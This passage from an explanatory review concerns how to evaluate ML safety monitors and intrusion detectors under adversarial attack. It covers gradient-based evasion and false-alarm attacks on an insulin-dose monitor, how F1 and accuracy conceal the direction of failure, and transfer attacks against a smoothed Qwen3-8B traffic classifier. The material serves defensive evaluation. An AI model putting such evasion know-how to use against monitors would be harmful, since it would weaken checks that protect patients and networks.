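The tests used two simulators with 20 patient profiles in total. Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the sensor data and ran white-box attacks that changed the input along the gradient. The penalty cut the share of flipped decisions by up to 22% on average for noise and 54% for the attacks. On undisturbed data, it raised the F1 score of a plain neural network from 0.89 to 0.91 on one simulator and from 0.71 to 0.82 on the other, but lowered that of an LSTM from 0.93 to 0.86 and from 0.95 to 0.90. Without the penalty, the LSTM was more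 fragile than the plain network, probably because a disturbance affected its memory as well as its current input. With the penalty, it kept the highest F1 under attack.

These percentages combine flipped decisions where the monitor missed a hazard with those where it blocked a safe dose, so the average could have improved mostly because of one of the two.

### Why accuracy and F1 hide the direction of failure

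Zhou and colleagues found that adding noise raised their plain network's F1 score on one simulator, and more noise raised it further. They suggest that the noise set off many new alarms, some of which coincided with real hazards the monitor had been missing, so recall rose while precision fell. Judged by F1 alone, the monitor improved with noise, but it would wrongly block more of a patient's doses.

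F1 can also give the same score to opposite failures. Suppose a test has 1,000 seconds of attack and 9,000 seconds of normal running, and the detector makes no errors before anyone attacks it:

| | After an evasion attack | After a false-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds missed | 500 | 0 |
| False-alarm seconds | 0 | 1,000 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 0% |
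| False alarm rate | 0% | 11% |
| False alarms per hour of normal running | 0 | 400 |

Many studies of sequence detectors, including *Fortifying Time Series*, use a point-adjusted F1, which counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any of them. This is reasonable for evasion, where one alarm may be enough. But it favours detectors that raise alarms often, since a stray alarm during a long anomaly counts as detecting all of it.

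Accuracy is even less informative when a detector has to name the kind of attack. In Raj and colleagues' test, the random forest's accuracy fell to about 27%, and about 27% of the records were harmless. A forest that classified every record as harmless would have that accuracy and miss every attack. A forest that recognised every harmless record but labelled every attack as the wrong kind of attack would have the same accuracy, yet it would raise an alarm on every attack and no false alarms. Raj and colleagues also report F1 for each kind of attack, which fell by up to 78% for scans and other reconnaissance and by only 0.04% for password guessing. Even these scores do not distinguish attacks classified as harmless from attacks classified as the wrong kind.

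### What to report instead

A useful evaluation reports the miss rate under an evasion attack, the false alarm rate under a false-alarm attack, and both rates without an attacker. Each attack needs its own perturbation set. Researchers should fix the threshold beforehand, using normal data, and keep it for all four measurements. Otherwise they can adjust it after seeing each attack and report two good rates that no single threshold achieves.

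For a sequence model, the miss rate should be the fraction of attacks that raise no alarm before the deadline, not the fraction of attack seconds missed. Zizzo and colleagues' strict standard is close to this.

Evaluations should report the number of alarms per hour alongside the false alarm rate, because the rate alone does not show how much work staff will have. Counting unbroken runs of alarms also helps, because staff may handle a ten-minute alarm as one incident, while 600 separate alarms would overwhelm them.

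Any rate measured under attack depends on the strength of the attack. The strongest attack tried gives a minimum for the damage, and a certificate gives a maximum. Li's tests of Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 allow a rough estimate of both. When an attacker could change each controllable feature by 0.05, attacks prepared on another model fooled the smoothed classifier on 8.6% of the connections it otherwise classified correctly. The classifier gets about 79% of connections right and is certified against changes of that size on 55%, so roughly 30% of its correct answers have no certificate. The success rate of the best possible attack is therefore between 8.6% and about 30%. Li gives one figure for all classes, so this range does not show how the damage divides between missed attacks and false alarms.
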